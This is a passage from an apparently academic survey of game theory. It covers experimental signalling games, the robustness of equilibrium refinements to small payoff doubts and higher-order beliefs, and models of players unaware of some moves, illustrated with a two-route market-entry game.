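Most of the departures came from senders, who tended to choose the message from the equilibrium that was better for their own type. In the game that tested the intuitive criterion, type 2 does better in the intuitive equilibrium and type 1 in the other. Type 2 sent the intuitive message 90% of the time, and type 1 only 50%. Banks and colleagues note that Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt saw similar behaviour in their test of the beer and quiche game, published in 1992.

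Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, then changed the payoffs without changing which equilibria existed or which refinements they satisfied. The new payoffs affected how play developed over time, and under some of them the less refined equilibrium became more common. No refinement based only on the final equilibrium can explain this result.

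Receivers usually responded well to what senders had been doing. After a few periods, they could often base their beliefs on experience, because senders had already sent messages that the equilibrium ruled out. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* reports similar learning among investors who bid for shares after seeing firms' signals. In those markets, the reasoning behind the intuitive criterion often failed when another sequential equilibrium was better for everyone.

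Forward induction predicted behavior poorly in an experiment on market entry. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2003), in *Forward induction and the excess capacity puzzle*, studied a game in which firms can recover only part of what they spend on capacity. An entrant who pays this cost should expect to earn it back by competing, and the incumbent should infer this. Forward induction therefore predicts that the incumbent will not keep the whole market, but in the experiment incumbents tended to keep it.

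### Actions that nobody mentioned

In the centipede, guessing and signalling experiments, people knew every available action before they chose. Experiments in which people meet an action they were not told about are much harder to find. *When Are Social Ties Associated with Strategic Behavior? (2026)* describes a centipede game that lasted at most five rounds, but the experimenters told participants nothing about when it would end. Participants still knew that they could pass or take, and they could guess that the game would stop at some point. A test of an unforeseen move would have to hide an action, for example by letting an entrant in the two-route game use a third route that was missing from the incumbent's instructions.

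## Do the refinements survive small doubts about the game?

The refinements in the earlier sections assume that all the players know the payoffs. A real incumbent might be slightly unsure what an entrant stands to gain. In the two-route entry game, this small doubt is enough to bring back the empty threat, which proper equilibrium and forward induction both exclude.

### An entrant with a reason to take Route 1

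Suppose that, with a small probability d, a sponsor pays the entrant 3 for using Route 1. Only the entrant knows whether it has a sponsor. A sponsored entrant gets 1 from Route 1 if the incumbent fights and 7 if the incumbent accommodates, so Route 1 is always its best choice. The incumbent's payoffs don't change.

If ordinary entrants stay out, anyone who comes in must have taken Route 1, as with the unusual entrant in the discussion of rationalizability. Fighting gives the incumbent a payoff 1 higher than accommodating on that route, so at the start of the game, planning to fight has an expected payoff d higher than planning to accommodate. An ordinary entrant who expects a fight strictly prefers to stay out. Each player's strategy is now the only best response to the other's, so this is a strict equilibrium, however small d is.

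Strict equilibria pass all the standard tests. Under Myerson's condition, an ordinary entrant is still much more likely to slip onto Route 2 than onto Route 1, but both slips eventually become rare compared with sponsored entrants. Forward induction no longer rules out the threat either, because a sponsored entrant could rationally enter and take Route 1.

The sensible equilibrium also survives. If ordinary entrants take Route 2, the incumbent accommodates as long as d is below 2/3. The doubt therefore removes the grounds for rejecting the threat without giving a reason to prefer it.

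### Which equilibria can such doubts justify?

Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1988), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, turned this idea into a general test. An analyst's model is only an approximation, so if a refinement rejects an equilibrium in the model but not in games arbitrarily close to the model, the analyst should hesitate to reject it. Fudenberg and colleagues call an equilibrium near strict if it is a limit of strict equilibria of games that approach the original one.

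The result depends on which games count as close to the original. In the paper's broadest definition, chance picks one of several versions of the game, which share the same tree but can have different payoffs. Players may have private information about which version they are in. The main version's probability must approach 1, and its payoffs must approach the original ones. The number of versions and the size of the payoffs must stay bounded. Under this definition, a combination of pure strategies is near strict if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

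To prove this, Fudenberg and colleagues suppose that each player is almost certainly "sane" but has a small chance of being "crazy". For every pure strategy, there is a crazy type for whom that strategy is dominant. If everyone is sane, the payoffs are almost the original ones. If someone else is crazy, a sane player's payoffs change to make following the equilibrium plan strictly best. Only a crazy player would make an unexpected move, so a sane player who sees one has good reason to carry out a plan that looked foolish in the original game.

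In the simple entry game with one route, this would require the incumbent to learn about its own payoffs from the entrant, by taking entry as a sign that a price war was profitable. That is possible if the entrant has done better market research, but it is often far-fetched. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore also consider doubts in which all players know their own payoffs and have independent private information. The threat in the simple game then fails, because the incumbent knows it would rather accommodate.

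The threat in the two-route game survives this restriction, because the sponsor changes only the entrant's payoffs. It survives even if the entrant first decides whether to enter and then picks a route, although it is not subgame perfect in that tree. In general, a pure equilibrium is near strict under this restriction exactly when arbitrarily small changes to the payoffs can make each player's strategy strictly best against some vanishing sequence of slips in the others' whole plans. Selten excluded the threat in the two-step tree by assuming that a player who slips once is no more likely to slip again, but a player with unusual payoffs who departs from the equilibrium once may well do so again.

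Fudenberg and colleagues also consider unusual payoffs that are correlated between players. These could justify player 2's plan to choose R in Selten's horse, just as correlated slips would.

Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that analysts should reject a pure Nash equilibrium only if they are certain that the model includes every inference players will draw about their own payoffs from other players' deviations. This condition is demanding, but it is easier to accept in the simple entry game than in a market where the entrant may know more about demand than the incumbent does.

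### The electronic mail game

A different kind of doubt can destroy an equilibrium that every refinement accepts. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who must coordinate when only one of them has been told which game they are playing. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) uses a version in which each player attacks or holds back. The table shows the payoffs in the good state.

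| | Attack | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.6, 0 |
| **Hold back** | 0, −0.6 | 0, 0 |

In the bad state, the payoff from attacking is 0.8 lower, so holding back is always better. The two states are equally likely, and only player 1 learns the state. If it is good, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's, and each computer then answers every message it receives. The network loses each message with probability 1/2, and the exchange ends when it loses one. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent and received, and then chooses whether to attack.

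If it were common knowledge that the state was good, both players attacking would be a strict equilibrium. A player should attack if the other attacks with probability at least 0.6.

Player 1 holds back in the bad state. If player 2 receives no message, either the state is bad, which has probability 1/2, or the network lost the first message, which has probability 1/4. Player 2 therefore thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the state is bad and player 1 is holding back, so player 2 holds back too. If player 1 sends a message and gets no answer, the network lost either the message, with probability 1/4, or the answer, with probability 1/8. There is again a 2/3 chance that player 2 is holding back, so player 1 holds back too. The same reasoning applies to every later message, so nobody ever attacks.

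After a hundred messages, both players know that the state is good, each knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels. A more reliable network would not help. If the network loses each message with probability ε, a player whose last message went unanswered thinks there is a 1/(2 − ε) chance that the message was lost. This is always more than 1/2, so the other player is too unlikely to attack for attacking to be worth the risk.

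### Remote beliefs can select any rationalizable action

Changing the bad state can reverse the result. Suppose attacking in the changed state has a payoff of 1.2 if the other player attacks and 0.2 otherwise, so that attacking is better there whatever the other player does. With half the messages lost, each player assigns at least 2/3 probability to the other attacking, which is above the required 0.6, so both attack however many messages they exchange. The players' beliefs in the two versions become almost the same over the first hundred levels, but their actions are opposite.

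Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this happens in general. They describe each player by a hierarchy of beliefs, which begins with beliefs about the payoffs and continues with beliefs about the other players' beliefs. They assume that every action is strictly dominant under some possible payoffs. If an action is rationalizable for a player in a finite model, one can make it that player's only rationalizable action by changing the first k levels of the player's beliefs as little as one likes and choosing the higher levels suitably. It remains the only one after any further change that is small enough.

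The two-route game shows how the proof works. Suppose every incumbent thinks there is a small chance d that the entrant has a sponsor for Route 1. We start with an unusual incumbent that profits from price wars and so always plans to fight. An ordinary entrant who is sure of facing this incumbent must stay out. An incumbent with the usual payoffs who expects either that entrant or a sponsored one must then plan to fight. An ordinary entrant who is sure of facing this second incumbent must also stay out, and so on. After many steps, the unusual incumbent appears only in remote beliefs about beliefs, yet Out and Fight are still the only rationalizable choices. If we start instead with an incumbent that always accommodates, the same steps lead to Route 2 and Accommodate.

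When only one action is rationalizable, any refinement of rationalizability must select it. An analyst who can observe only finitely many levels of belief cannot tell which of these nearby situations is the real one. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a refinement's only robust predictions are those that hold for every rationalizable strategy. In the two-route game, the analyst can then predict that an ordinary entrant will not take Route 1, but cannot predict whether it will enter by Route 2 or stay out.

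The theorem is harder to extend to game trees, because a plan for a position that play never reaches cannot be strictly dominant. Weinstein and Yildiz dealt with this by adding small slips. Wang's *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a theorem of this kind in dynamic games. In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, Weinstein and Yildiz extend their result to repeated games, where small changes in beliefs can make any feasible payoffs the only rationalizable ones, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure alone.

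### Which doubts are small?

One reply is that the richness assumption allows too many doubts. Penta (2013) notes that the assumption means giving up all common knowledge about payoffs, which makes the test unnecessarily demanding in many settings. If players commonly know that certain payoffs are impossible, some of the chains that the theorem relies on may lack a starting point.

Another reply is that the electronic mail game is hardly a small departure from a game in which the good state is certain, because before anyone receives information that state has only an even chance of occurring. Weinstein and Yildiz focus on situations with no stage before players receive information, where players simply have the beliefs they have. They acknowledge that such a stage would allow stronger predictions. Suppose a researcher initially thinks the good state may be common knowledge, and then observes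 many levels of belief consistent with it. Since long exchanges of messages are very rare, the researcher should become almost certain that the good state is common knowledge.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a stricter standard for when players almost have common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. In the electronic mail game, the good state is never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. Common p-belief would require a group of situations, all in the good state, in which each player gives probability at least p to being in the group. No such group exists, because in its situation with the fewest messages, one player would think it more likely than not that the other had seen one message fewer and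 was outside the group.

If the payoffs are almost certain to be common p-belief for p close to 1, every strict equilibrium of the original game survives. This preserves the equilibrium in which both players attack, but it does not help a refinement rule out the threat in the two-route game. Whenever the entrant has no sponsor, the incumbent assigns probability 1 − d to there being none, and the entrant knows this. The absence of a sponsor is then common (1 − d)-belief, so the doubt is small even by this demanding standard.

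Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, reverse the test used by Fudenberg and colleagues, in which one carefully chosen doubt is enough to justify an equilibrium. They call an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs are almost always the original ones has an equilibrium with similar behaviour.

Kajii and Morris give a condition that is sufficient for robustness. For each player i, find a probability pᵢ such that i's equilibrium action is a best response whenever i is at least that confident that the others will play their parts. The equilibrium is robust if

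p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ < 1.

In the good state of the electronic mail game, holding back is robust because each player needs to be only 0.4 confident that the other will hold back, for a total of 0.8. To attack, each needs to be 0.6 confident that the other will attack, for a total of 1.2.

In a chain of messages, holding back can spread from one situation to the next even if the next is almost 1.5 times as likely, so a very unlikely bad state can affect nearly every situation. Attacking can spread only if each situation is at most 2/3 as likely as the one before, so the whole chain has at most three times the probability of the situation where it began.

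In the two-route game, Route 2 is the entrant's best response if the incumbent accommodates with probability at least 1/7. Accommodating is the incumbent's best response if the incumbent thinks the probability of Route 2 is at least 1/3. These two thresholds add up to 10/21, which is less than 1, so (Route 2, Accommodate) is robust. The threat is not robust, because the entrant's sponsor might instead pay for Route 2. Anyone who entered would then use Route 2, so the incumbent would accommodate, and ordinary entrants would come in too.

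This test gives a satisfying answer here, but some games have no robust equilibrium. In an example from Kajii and Morris, three players each choose Heads, Tails or Safe. Safe always gives 1/4. A player who chooses Heads or Tails wins 1 by differing from the player before them in a circle, loses 1 by matching, and gets 0 if that player chooses Safe. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose Safe, and it is strict. But a tiny chance that one player is committed to Heads can lead a second to choose Tails, which leads the third to choose Heads, and so on around the circle. Kajii and Morris show that, with suitable information, nobody ever chooses Safe.

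*Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) extends the test to models that already include uncertainty. In its example, two players should choose the same action in one state and different actions in another, but neither knows which state has occurred. Every pair of actions gives each player an average payoff of 1/2. A nearby game has only one equilibrium, in which private signals lead the players to coordinate correctly almost all the time, for an average payoff close to 1. Neither player learns much about the state from their own signal. No equilibrium of the original model is robust, because the players' choices there cannot be correlated in this way.

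### Specifying the doubt

In 1990 Kreps criticised refinements for not explaining why players tremble, and called for complete theories that do. Kajii and Morris (2020), in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, show how to explain the trembles in trembling-hand perfection. They replace slips with a small chance that each player is committed to some action, independently of the others. An equilibrium of a payoff table is perfect if at least one sequence of commitment probabilities justifies it, where the probabilities shrink to zero but stay positive for every action. It is strictly perfect, in Okada's sense, if it survives every sequence of independent commitment probabilities that shrink to zero.

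Myerson's ordering is less convincing under this interpretation. People may take more care to avoid worse mistakes, but a sponsored entrant on Route 1 is not making a mistake. There is no general reason to expect entrants with an incentive to take Route 1 to be rarer than those with an incentive to take Route 2.

An analyst could instead estimate how common each kind of entrant is. The condition for fighting is the same as it was for slips, except that entrants committed to each route replace the mistakes. The incumbent could look for evidence of how common these entrants are in similar markets, but the payoff table doesn't show which slips are more common.

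The prediction now depends on probabilities that may be very small and hard to estimate. But a refinement has the same problem, since rejecting the threat also requires an assumption about which route an unexpected entrant probably took. Stating the doubt openly at least lets others dispute it, although the incumbent can assign probabilities only to routes it has thought of.

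## How does an unforeseen move differ from an unlikely one?

Trembles, consistent beliefs and small doubts about payoffs all concern moves that a player already knows are possible. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, begin with a game in which one player does not know about every possible move. Player A can go down, which ends the game, or across, which lets player B choose between down and across.

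| How the game ends | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes down** | 1 | 1 |
| **A goes across, B goes down** | 2 | 3 |
| **A goes across, B goes across** | 0 | 2 |

In one Nash equilibrium, A goes across and B goes down, and backward induction gives the same prediction. But suppose A does not know that B can go down. As far as A can tell, going across leads to a payoff of 0, so A goes down and both players get 1. A would go across if A knew B's strategy, but that strategy uses a move A has never thought of.

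If A had thought of the move and given it probability zero, A could find the mistake by comparing B's payoffs of 3 and 2, but a player who has never thought of the move can't make that comparison. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes unawareness as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information". Halpern and Rêgo's examples include customers who don't know that they can complain, an army that has not imagined a technology its enemy has, and investors who have never heard of a complicated hedging strategy.

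### An expert's surprising advice

Being unaware of a possibility can also lead to different choices than assigning it probability zero. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows this with a decision maker who must choose policy 0 or policy 1. Policy 0 is right in state 0 and policy 1 in state 1. An expert sees the state and recommends a policy. Both lose 1 if the policy does not match the state, and the expert loses another 10 by lying about the state. The expert therefore loses at most 1 by being honest and at least 10 by lying, so a rational expert never lies.

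Suppose the decision maker is certain of state 0, but the expert recommends policy 1. If the decision maker has thought of state 1 but given it probability zero, they can explain the advice in two ways: the state is 1, or the expert lied. By forward induction, they look for an explanation in which the expert is rational, conclude that the state is 1 and follow the advice. If the decision maker has never thought of state 1, the only explanation they can think of is that the expert irrationally gave up 10 to tell a lie, so they ignore the advice and choose policy 0.

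Someone who has thought of state 1 might still ignore the advice by treating it as a slip. Suppose state 1 has a small probability ε, and the expert recommends the wrong policy by mistake with probability δ. After a recommendation of policy 1, state 1 is more likely than state 0 if

ε(1 − δ) > δ(1 − ε),

which means ε > δ. The decision maker should therefore follow the advice if state 1 is more likely than a slip. But someone who has never thought of state 1 will not follow it, however rare the expert's mistakes are.

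The surprise could prompt the decision maker to think of a new state, but not necessarily the right one. Heifetz and colleagues describe a decision maker who imagines a state in which policy 1 is good for the expert and bad for the decision maker. This imagined state explains the recommendation as well as state 1 does, but it gives the decision maker a reason to reject the advice.

Another way to tell unawareness from probability zero is to offer someone different contracts. Suppose a person buying a firm is indifferent to a clause that would cost money if a certain event occurred. The buyer may have given the event probability zero. But that cannot be the explanation if the buyer is also indifferent to a clause that would cost money if the event did not occur, because an event and its opposite cannot both have probability zero. A buyer who has never thought of the event might ignore both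 clauses, as long as reading them does not bring the event to mind.

### Games that look different to different players

Halpern and Rêgo describe these situations with several game trees instead of one. Each tree, called an augmented game, is based on the underlying game and also records the awareness level of the player to move at each position, meaning the sequences of moves that player is aware of. One augmented game describes what can actually happen and how the players' awareness changes during play. The others describe how the situation looks to a particular player, or how one player thinks it looks to another. A rule links each position to the augmented game that the player to move believes is being played, and to the positions in that game that the player considers possible.

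Several conditions keep these views coherent. Players never forget a move they have thought of. A player who is unaware of a move cannot believe that someone else is aware of it, since that belief would require having the move in mind. If players are unsure what others are aware of, their view of the game includes a chance move that determines it.

For example, suppose A and B both know every move in the two-move game, but A thinks there is a probability p that B has not thought of going down. A's view then starts with a chance move that makes B unaware with probability p. An unaware B would believe in a smaller game, in which B can only go across and A knows of no other move for B either. If an aware B would go down, A's expected payoff from going across is

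2(1 − p) + 0 × p = 2 − 2p,

which is more than 1 if p is below 1/2. If p is above 1/2, A goes down and both players get 1, even though neither is unaware of anything.

Heifetz and colleagues use a family of trees. The fullest tree contains every possible path, and the theorist deletes paths to make the poorer ones. In an ordinary game, a player's information set contains the position the player has reached. Here, it can lie in a poorer tree instead. When the expert recommends policy 1 in state 1, play is in the fuller tree, but the decision maker's information set is in a tree where state 0 is the only state. If players become aware of more as the game goes on, their later information sets lie in fuller trees. But players always expect their current view of the game to last, even when the next move will change it.

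Heifetz and colleagues consider their approach simpler than Halpern and Rêgo's. The latter also puts information sets in the underlying game, so it needs extra conditions to relate those sets to the ones in the players' views.

Feinberg (2020), in *Games with Unawareness*, describes unawareness using a collection of ordinary games. One game represents how Alice sees the situation, another how she thinks Bob sees it, another how she thinks Bob thinks she sees it, and so on. In the following example, both players know the whole table, but Alice thinks Bob has not thought of her action a₃, and Bob knows she thinks this. Alice's payoff is listed first.

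| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **a₂** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **a₃** | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium of the full table is (a₂, b₁), which gives each player 2. Without a₃, (a₁, b₂) is also an equilibrium, and it is better for both players. If Alice expects Bob to play b₂, she picks a₃ to get 4 instead of 3. Bob foresees this and picks b₃, so Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1. Each gets less than the 2 they would get in the equilibrium of the full game, even though both know they are playing it.

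Feinberg's method becomes long when players move in sequence. Heifetz and colleagues point out that even an ordinary game tree then needs infinitely many copies, one for each view a player can have of another view. When some players have not thought of another player, Feinberg gives that player a default action so that the others can calculate their payoffs. Halpern and Rêgo question this approach because it is not clear what the default should be.

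Harsanyi turned doubts about a game's structure into a chance move that all the players know about. Treating unawareness the same way, by letting chance decide which picture of the game a player has, changes the situation. Suppose a player can choose a or b but has thought only of a. In the combined game, the player would know about b but be certain that it was unavailable. The player could then test this by trying to choose b, and the game would not specify what happened next. Heifetz and colleagues add that players who become aware of something new may switch to another picture even though nothing has contradicted the old one, a switch that Bayes' rule never requires.

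### Equilibrium when players' pictures differ

An ordinary strategy is a complete plan, but nobody can plan for a position they have never thought of. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate local strategy for every game that the player might believe in. Let σ contain all the local strategies, and let Γ be a game that player i might believe in. σ is a generalized Nash equilibrium if, for every such i and Γ and every alternative local strategy τ,

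U(i, Γ)(σ) ≥ U(i, Γ)(τ, all the other local strategies in σ).

Here U(i, Γ) is player i's expected payoff if Γ is the true game. Each local strategy has to be a best response in the game the player believes is being played, even if that belief is wrong. If everyone is aware of everything and knows that the others are too, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

The definition treats versions of a player who picture the game differently as different people. Players who learn of a new move cannot change what they did before, and they could not have prepared for a move they had never thought of.

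To prove that every such game has an equilibrium, Halpern and Rêgo combine the views into one large ordinary game. Chance first picks one of the views, each with positive probability, and the players then play it. Each version of a player becomes a separate player, who gets the usual payoffs if chance picked the view this version believes in and 0 otherwise. The Nash equilibria of the large game correspond exactly to the generalized Nash equilibria of the original one. There may be infinitely many views, and so infinitely many players, and a game with infinitely many players can lack an equilibrium. The large game still has one because each version has only finitely many information sets, its payoff depends on only finitely many other versions, and no player forgets what they knew or did.

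These equilibria again allow empty threats. In the two-move game, for any value of p, there is an equilibrium in which B plans to go across even when aware of the better move. A goes down, so B never has to carry out the plan. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, argue that unawareness makes such plans harder to defend. In an ordinary game, one can imagine a player giving the strategy to a computer program and leaving, so the program will carry out any threat. A player who may become aware of new moves must be able to rewrite the program, and so can also drop the threat.

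Rêgo and Halpern therefore extend sequential equilibrium to these games. Each version of a player has beliefs only about the positions it considers possible, and the usual conditions on strategies and beliefs apply. This rules out B's plan to go across, because an aware B who gets to move would receive 3 from going down and only 2 from going across.

A generalized sequential equilibrium always exists, but proving this takes a further step after gluing the views together. Rêgo and Halpern show why with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In their example, Alice moves first and can also escape, which ends the game and gives her 5. She escapes, so Bob does not expect to move. If he has to move in the glued game, he could conclude that chance had picked a view other than the one he believes in. In that other view his payoff is 0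 whatever he does, so cooperating would be optimal, even though it is strictly dominated in the game he thinks he is playing. Rêgo and Halpern exclude this by allowing each version of a player to believe only in positions from its own view, and prove that an equilibrium with this restriction always exists.

Slips cannot make a player think of a new move, so the description of the game has to specify when each player becomes aware of something.

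### An incumbent that has never thought of Route 2

In the two-route entry game, suppose the incumbent knows about Route 1 but has never thought of Route 2. The entrant knows about both routes and knows what the incumbent has overlooked. This is the game as the incumbent sees it, with the entrant's payoff first.

| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Route 1** | −2, 0 | 4, −1 |

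If someone enters, the incumbent concludes that the entrant took Route 1, so it fights to get 0 instead of −1. The entrant would then get −1 from Route 2 and −2 from Route 1, so it stays out. This is the only generalized sequential equilibrium.

Generalized Nash equilibrium gives a less definite answer. In the incumbent's picture, the entrant stays out if the incumbent would fight with probability at least 2/3, so the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight with probability, say, 3/4. But the actual entrant would then enter, because Route 2 would give it an expected payoff of 6 − 7 × 3/4 = 0.75. Sequential rationality rules out the incumbent's plan, because an incumbent who sees entry strictly prefers to fight.

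Play follows the same path as in (Out, Fight), but the threat is no longer empty. If the incumbent had thought of Route 2 and given it probability zero, it would still expect Route 2 after an entry under both proper equilibrium and forward induction, because Route 2 strictly dominates Route 1. An incumbent that has not thought of Route 2 cannot make this comparison. It also has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, since taking Route 1 would be rational for an entrant that expected accommodation. By contrast, the decision maker who heard the surprising advice at least had to conclude that the expert was irrational.

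The incumbent gains from its ignorance, because it gets 2, while an incumbent that knew about both routes would get 1 in the equilibrium (Route 2, Accommodate). Being unaware works like the binding contract to fight in the simple entry game. Ignorance can also help a firm when two firms choose how much to produce. In a standard model with a linear demand curve, a firm that does not know it has a rival produces as much as a monopolist. If the rival knows this, the unaware firm earns as much as if it had committed to a quantity first.

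But the incumbent's ignorance deters entry only if the entrant is sufficiently sure of it. Suppose the entrant thinks there is a probability p that the incumbent is unaware of Route 2, and that an aware incumbent would accommodate. Route 2 then gives the entrant 6 − 7p on average, so the entrant enters if p is below 6/7. If the incumbent turns out to be unaware, there is a price war and each firm gets −1.

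The result also depends on which route the incumbent has overlooked. If it knows about Route 2 but not Route 1, it accommodates anyone who enters, and the entrant takes Route 2.

### Suspecting that something is missing

A player may suspect that there are moves they have not thought of. Halpern and Rêgo represent this awareness of unawareness by adding a "virtual move" to the game as the player sees it. The virtual move stands for whatever the player has not thought of, and the payoffs after it are the player's estimates, which may be far from the real ones. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program that looks some moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is instead of searching to the end of the game. Because of such a suspicion, a country that fears an unknown weapon may be more willing to make peace, and someone who expects to discover more options may put off a decision.

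An incumbent that has never thought of Route 2 might suspect that there is some other way in. Suppose it adds a virtual route and estimates that accommodating an entrant there would be better than fighting by an amount v. If it sees an entry and gives the virtual route probability q, it should accommodate when

qv > 1 − q,

because fighting is better by 1 on Route 1. The true value of v for Route 2 is 2, so an incumbent that guessed it correctly would accommodate if q were above 1/3. But it has to choose q and v without knowing what the route is. If it assumed that the unknown route was like Route 1, v would be negative and it would always fight.

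Heifetz and colleagues use placeholders in a similar way. In their example, a doctoral student knows of two possible thesis topics. The student's professor wants the student to have the best topic and can either reveal something new or suggest a book. The student suspects that the book contains something useful and expects to gain more by reading it than by being told. The student reads it, finds two new topics, one better than either of the originals and one worse, and picks the better one. The decision to read depended only on the student's estimate of the gain, because the student did not yet know of the new topics.

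It is not obvious how to justify such a suspicion. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, show that under standard logical definitions of belief and awareness, a player cannot believe that there are propositions they are unaware of. They argue that experience can still support the possibility, because someone who has often overlooked things, and who sees other people overlooking things now, has reason to think their own list is incomplete. This gives the incumbent some basis for a positive q, but much less for choosing v.

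### Doubts about what others have thought of

Unawareness can also replace trembles in a refinement. In Meier and Schipper's unawareness perfect equilibrium, each player is aware of every action but doubts whether the others are. An opponent who is aware of only one action will take it, however bad it is, so a small chance of such opponents gives every combination of the others' actions positive probability. An equilibrium is unawareness perfect if it is a limit of equilibria as these doubts shrink to zero.

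Meier and Schipper proved that a Nash equilibrium of a payoff table passes the test exactly when no player uses a weakly dominated strategy. Their reasoning resembles the argument for trembling-hand perfection in two-player games, but it uses doubts about awareness instead of accidental mistakes.

With two players, the test therefore accepts the same equilibria as the trembling-hand test applied to the payoff table. With three or more, it can accept additional equilibria, such as (T, R, D) in Selten's horse, because a player's doubts about different opponents can be correlated, whereas the slips in Selten's test are independent.

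The test rules out the threat to fight in the simple entry game but not in the two-route game, where the incumbent can justify fighting if entrants that have thought only of Route 1 are at least twice as likely as those that will take Route 2. An entrant that expected a fight would stay out if it had thought of doing so, even if it did not know about Route 2. For unawareness, rather than clumsiness, to explain taking Route 1, the doubt that supports the threat must therefore be about entrants that have overlooked both Route 2 and the possibility of staying out.

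## What happens once an unforeseen move comes to light?

An incumbent that has never thought of Route 2 may find out about it when the entrant mentions or uses it. Heifetz and colleagues argue that equilibrium is a poor guide to what happens next. Game theorists usually justify an equilibrium as the end point of a learning process or as something the players agreed on or came to expect beforehand. But a player who discovers a new move had no chance to form expectations about a game they had not imagined, and has no ready-made convention for how to continue.

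Heifetz and colleagues extend extensive-form rationalizability, in which players adopt the most rational explanation that fits the moves they observe. At each information set, a player has beliefs about the strategies in their current picture of the game and judges the other players' rationality by what they seem to be aware of. A player who learns of a new move reconsiders what the opponents did earlier. If an opponent revealed the move, Heifetz and colleagues consider it implausible that this was an accident, so the player should ask what the opponent hoped to gain. Heifetz and colleagues prove that every player in a finite game has at least one strategy that survives every round of elimination.

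### A refusal and a silence

In their main example, two people each choose a concert. The table shows the payoffs when player II can choose any of the three concerts. Player I's choices are in the rows, and player I's payoff is listed first.

| | Bach | Stravinsky | Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Mozart** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

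Suppose the Mozart concert is in a distant town, and player II can go only if player I lends the car. Player II knows about the concert and sees whether player I lends the car. With the car, player II always does best by going to Mozart, so player I can get 2 by lending it and going there too. Refusing and going to Stravinsky gives player I at most 1. Refusing and going to Bach gives player I 3p, where p is the probability that player II also chooses Bach, so that choice makes sense if p is at least 2/3.

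If player I refuses, player II can therefore work out that player I is going to Bach, and does best to go there too. Player I foresees this, so refuses and gets 3. Player II gets 1, whereas with the car both would have gone to Mozart and player II would have got 6.

Now suppose the Mozart concert is in town, but player II has never heard of it. Player I can mention it or keep quiet. If player I keeps quiet, player II sees an ordinary choice between Bach and Stravinsky. Player II doesn't know that player I has passed up a payoff of 2, so can't infer anything from the silence and may go to either concert. Player I keeps quiet if p seems to be at least 2/3, and otherwise mentions Mozart. They may both go to Bach, both go to Mozart, or go to different concerts and get nothing.

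Not knowing about an action is therefore different from being unable to take it. In this game, unawareness makes the prediction less definite, but Heifetz and colleagues note that in other games it makes the prediction more definite.

A player may even use an option just to reveal it. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, describes a coordination game that two people play twice. Each time, player 1 can take a sure payoff of 2 instead of playing, but player 2 is unaware of this at first. If player 1 played in the first round, player 2 would not know that she had given up the 2. So she can take the 2 in the first round and play in the second. Player 2 then knows what she gave up by playing, and infers that she is aiming for the result she prefers.

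### When does it pay to reveal a move?

In the two-route entry game, suppose the incumbent knows only about Route 1, and the entrant can tell the incumbent about Route 2 before deciding whether to enter. If the entrant says nothing, it stays out and gets 0. If it mentions Route 2, the incumbent expects any entrant to use that route and accommodates, so the entrant enters and gets 6.

A player benefits from revealing a move if the opponent's response would be better for the player than it would be if the opponent didn't know about the move. The entrant can be sure of benefiting, because an incumbent who didn't know about the move would fight. In the Mozart game, Player I has to weigh a payoff of 2 from revealing the move against a chance of 3 from keeping quiet.

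A player benefits from staying silent when the new information would make them look worse. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2023), Francetich and Schipper study a buyer who offers contracts to a supplier without having thought of every production cost the supplier might have. If she has overlooked only costs lower than those she has in mind, no supplier tells her about them. If she knew lower costs were possible, any supplier would look less attractive to her, and a low-cost supplier can earn more from a contract designed for higher costs.

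Competition can prevent a player from gaining by staying silent. Heifetz and colleagues describe a model by Schipper and Woo in which election candidates choose which issues to raise with which voters. Rivals can raise the issues a candidate would rather leave out, so the result is the same as if voters had known about every issue from the start.

### What caution adds

Extensive-form rationalizability allows some disclosures that make little sense. Suppose the incumbent in the two-route game knows about Route 2 but has overlooked Route 1. It would accommodate, so the entrant can get 6 without saying anything. Mentioning Route 1 cannot help the entrant and might make the incumbent fight. The entrant may still mention it, because the concept lets the entrant be certain that the incumbent would accommodate anyway.

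Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, rule this out by requiring caution. In each round of elimination, a player must give positive probability to every strategy of the others that survived the previous round and could have led to the current position. After the first round, an incumbent that knows about both routes might still fight, because it has not yet ruled out Route 1. In the second round, the entrant must allow for this risk, so it doesn't mention Route 1.

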